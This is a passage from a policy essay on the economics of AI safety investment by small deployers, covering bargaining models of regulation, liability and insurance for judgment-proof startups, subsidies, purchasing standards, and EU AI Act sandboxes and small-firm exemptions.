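A deployer that adapts a general model shares the safety work with the model's developer, and each may hope that the other will do it. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this relationship as a bargain. The developer and the adapting firm agree how to split the revenue, the developer builds the model, and then the firm improves it. The paper's analysis concerns performance, but its outcomes fit safety work well. The firm may contribute by improving the model, free-ride by selling it unchanged, or abstain from using it. A startup that rents a model and launches it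 without testing free-rides in this sense.

Two years later, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added safety and a regulator. The regulator announces minimum safety levels before the companies bargain. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final safety level, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. With the paper's simplest numbers, the profits of the developer ($U_G$) and the adapting firm ($U_D$) are

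$$U_G = \delta\beta_1 - \beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\beta_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

where $\beta_0$ is the model's safety when the developer hands it over, $\beta_1$ is its final safety, and $\delta$ is the developer's share of the revenue. The table assumes an even split. The first and last rows are the paper's own examples, and the middle row follows from the same formulas.

| Rule | Safety at handover | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
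|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Firm must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and firm 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule in the middle row makes the product less safe than no rule at all. Without a rule, the firm adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so the developer's work raises the final level and the revenue. Once the firm has to reach 0.40, it will make up any shortfall itself, so the developer can do nothing and still collect half the revenue. When the revenue is split evenly, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, some weak rule on the firm alone will reduce safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

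The strong rule on both companies doubles safety and raises both profits. The companies could have agreed to this without a regulator, but the firm would have gained by cutting back at the last step, after the developer had spent its money. A rule prevents this by making the promise binding. This may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation, though they have less flattering reasons too.

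The model assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it, and that regulators can measure it and enforce the minimum perfectly. It leaves out harm to outsiders, and its safety levels have no units, so nobody can convert 0.40 into an attack success rate. The model fits free open-weight models worst. The retailer pays Meta nothing for Llama, so Meta's share of the revenue is zero, and the formula wrongly predicts that Meta would do no safety work.

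The backfiring result also depends on the model's assumptions. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider that supplies several competing firms, and found that a minimum standard for the firms never reduced investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's provider does its safety work before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge for any money that work saves the firms in meeting the standard. In the earlier model, the companies fix the split before the developer does its safety work, so the developer gets nothing extra.

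Even so, Tsoy's provider may invest too little, because it collects only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, since fewer accidents lower their costs and give them an advantage over rivals. This doesn't show that they invest enough for the public, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. The model also assumes identical firms and perfect enforcement.

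It seems unwise to base a law on either model's numbers alone. But in both models, the upstream developer has too little reason to invest, and a minimum standard for that developer can help.

### Firms too poor to pay damages

Courts can make deployers pay for the harm they cause, but only if the deployers have the money. Suppose a startup has $50,000 in the bank, and a bad answer from its chatbot could do $1 million of harm. Spending $5,000 on testing would cut the chance of this from 2% to 1%, reducing the expected harm by $10,000. But the startup can't lose more than the $50,000 it has, so testing would reduce its own expected losses by only $500, and it skips the testing even though it could afford it. A company with $1 million to lose would pay for the testing.

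Lawyers call a firm like this judgment-proof. Its shortage of money weakens its incentive to test. A $5,000 grant without conditions wouldn't help, because the startup would still have no reason to spend it on testing.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to test. An insurer covering the full $1 million would have to charge the startup at least $20,000 without testing and $10,000 with it, so testing would save $10,000. The insurer would have to know the odds and check that the testing took place, which is difficult for a new product with no history of claims. Even the lower premium is more than the startup's entire low safety budget of $8,900. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which deals with the most advanced models, notes that requiring AI companies to join a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would also in effect make them fund joint safety research.

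The law can also let injured people claim from a company further up the supply chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. Where several parties could each reduce it, any party the law doesn't hold liable will do too little. According to the book, no country has yet deliberately divided this liability.

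According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with a provider's duties. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software and components liable even if they were not careless. A person harmed by a startup that can't pay damages might therefore have a claim against a supplier that can. But a supplier can't control whether a startup tests its product, and a supplier held liable for every customer's mistakes may raise its prices or refuse small customers.

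### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Who pays | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants or vouchers | Taxpayers | Lets a deployer with no spare cash buy testing or expert help | Pays for work that deployers would have done anyway |
| Free computing | Taxpayers or cloud companies | Lowers the cost of training and automated tests | Saves little, and ties deployers to one supplier |
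| Publicly commissioned datasets | Taxpayers | Fills gaps that no buyer would fill alone | Goes out of date, or replaces data that firms would have bought |
| Shared testing services | Taxpayers, or users through fees | Supplies skill as well as money | Has long queues, and leaves deployers unable to test for themselves |
| Duties on upstream developers | Developers, then their customers | Fixes a fault once for everyone | Raises prices, or makes developers withdraw models |
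| Liability and insurance | Deployers and suppliers, then their customers | Gives companies a reason to prevent harm to others | Has little effect on uninsured firms with no assets |
| Purchasing standards | Bidders, then the public buyer | Rewards safety before a product goes into use | Shuts out small bidders, or rewards paperwork |

Vouchers could help deployers that lack money, but many would go to those that already test, as 84% of developers said they did in the survey by Gao and colleagues. If a government gave $10,000 vouchers to 1,000 similar deployers, only 160 would be starting from little or no testing, so the government would spend $62,500 for each new tester. This overstates the waste, because some of the other 840 might use the vouchers to test better. A government could reduce the waste by offering vouchers only for days of an experienced engineer's time, which small deployers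 lack more than they lack data.

Free computing would cover one of the smallest costs in the worked budgets. Part of such a subsidy could end up with the suppliers of general models, because they also sell the computing for fine-tuning, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes.

For public datasets, Tsoy's formula gives a way to estimate how much private spending they displace. If a firm would buy $K$ examples with no help, and the shared data is worth $S$ of the firm's own examples, the firm buys

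$$k = \max(0,\; K - S)$$

Suppose $K$ is 2,000. If the shared data is equivalent to 1,500 examples, the firm buys only 500, which saves it money but leaves its model as safe as before. If the shared data is equivalent to 3,000, the firm buys nothing and its model becomes safer. A deployer that would have bought nothing gets the full benefit of either dataset. Public money therefore does the most good when it funds data that nobody is buying, such as safety data in Hausa or checked answers about housing law.

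A subsidy can even increase risk. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a company that receives a reward for reporting hazards. Its reports help people prepare, but they also encourage a rival to pursue the same technology. If the company has little of its own at stake, a small reward can reduce the risk of an accident, but once the reward passes a certain size, the rival's extra activity outweighs the benefit. If the company already has enough at stake, any reward increases the risk. This concern applies mainly to leading developers, because a report that a chatbot gave bad advice about antifreeze would not encourage rivals to copy the chatbot.

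Purchasing standards suit public bodies because they buy a lot and can refuse to buy. FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its ranking of leading models. It lists attacks that a leading model should withstand, and is based entirely on defences that at least one developer already uses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. The developer would then have to make its model meet the standard, and a housing office would benefit without testing for these attacks itself.

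But the standard would not make the housing office's chatbot safe. FAR.AI stresses that a model can meet it and still be insecure. The standard covers misuse such as help with weapons, so New York's business chatbot could have run on a model that met it and still given landlords the wrong answer about housing vouchers. A public buyer also needs to set a condition for the finished product, such as a minimum score on questions that a lawyer has checked. Writing those questions once for many towns would spare each small bidder the cost.

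### What existing programmes pay for

Most public and industry money for AI safety goes to research. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. The pet retailer can't apply for any of this money to fix its chatbot this year, though £27 million would pay for about 19,000 such repairs at £1,400 each. The research could still be a good use of the money, because a fine-tuning method that never damaged safety would make all those repairs unnecessary.

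The AI Safety Fund has a similar purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. The fund pays independent researchers to study and test advanced models, including for biological and cyber risks. Small deployers may benefit from this research, but they don't receive grants to make their own products safer.

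The US National AI Research Resource provides computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from other agencies and technology companies. The pilot has supported several hundred research projects, and in 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version. The pilot mainly serves researchers and teachers. Small businesses that already hold federal grants can also apply, but most startups cannot get access.

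The EU's AI Act comes closest to helping deployers directly. The European Commission's *Article 62* requires member states to organise training for small firms, deployers and local public authorities, answer their questions about the law, and take small firms' size into account when setting fees for official assessments. The EU's AI Office has to provide templates and a single information platform. These measures help with skill more than with money, and the Act is the only one of these programmes that could reach all three test cases.

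The Act also gives small firms priority in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Small firms take part free of charge, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online guide to the Act. If they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, they won't face administrative fines, but they still have to pay for any harm to other people. A sandbox can therefore give a startup expert advice without removing its reason to be careful.

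It is too early to judge the results. According to a summary by the European Parliament, each member state has until 2 August 2027 to get at least one AI sandbox running, and the AI Office may set up another for the whole EU. ACT, a trade group for small developers, complains in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that the entry requirements for the EU-wide sandbox and the benefits of taking part are still unclear.

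The Commission has also tried to make sandboxes of all kinds work in similar ways across the EU. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, says the Commission's September proposal is non-binding but could quietly simplify regulation. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that member states agreed on common principles on 4 December. They also agreed to keep the paperwork light, which matters to very small companies.

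### Exempting small firms or helping them

In July 2026 the EU eased the AI Act for smaller companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends several concessions to companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized firm. ACT lists simpler technical documentation and a quality-management system scaled to the company's size, for companies with up to about 750 employees. The law also postpones the duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products such as toys and lifts to August 2028.

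Small firms have good reason to complain about compliance costs. ACT cites Commission assessments that put the cost of compliance for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros, more than the startup's high safety budget. Compliance, like safety data, is mostly a fixed cost. The authorities also caused some of the burden. The European Union admits in the new law that delays in technical standards and national arrangements made compliance harder than expected.

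An exemption saves that money immediately, while help takes years to organise. But an exemption removes useful testing along with useless paperwork. A bad answer is just as harmful when it comes from a small company, as FoloToy's teddy bear showed. An exemption also weakens the safety incentive for the firms with the least to lose in court, and it gives a growing company a reason to stay just below the threshold.

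It is hard to set a fine that deters a small firm without bankrupting it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a company that gives regulators misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm the limit is whichever is lower, so a startup with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €20,000, which may be too little to deter it. But a fine of €7.5 million would bankrupt the startup, and the regulator would never collect most of it.

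The bargaining models give some support to lighter duties for small adapting firms, as long as upstream developers keep theirs. In an example by Laufer and colleagues with three adapting firms, a minimum standard for the developer alone made all three products slightly safer, while a weak standard for the firms alone made two of them less safe. The EU has moved roughly in this direction with the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties but left the rules for general-purpose models untouched. But those rules do not amount to a minimum safety level, and no upstream developer can check a town's housing advice.

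A better compromise is to reduce the paperwork and keep the tests. The basic testing, screening and review in the startup's low budget cost a small fraction of what ACT says compliance costs. A government could require these basic checks of every deployer whose product could seriously hurt someone. It could also supply templates and test questions, and pay for an engineer's help for deployers that have nobody who can use them. ACT asked for practical tools like these, but says its members mostly got changes to the legal text.

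The EU already applies something like this to one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and general ones where such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The law's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters and checks on user requests. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, and the provider must be able to show that they work. Small providers get no general exemption, but they can use any method that works, including a free one.
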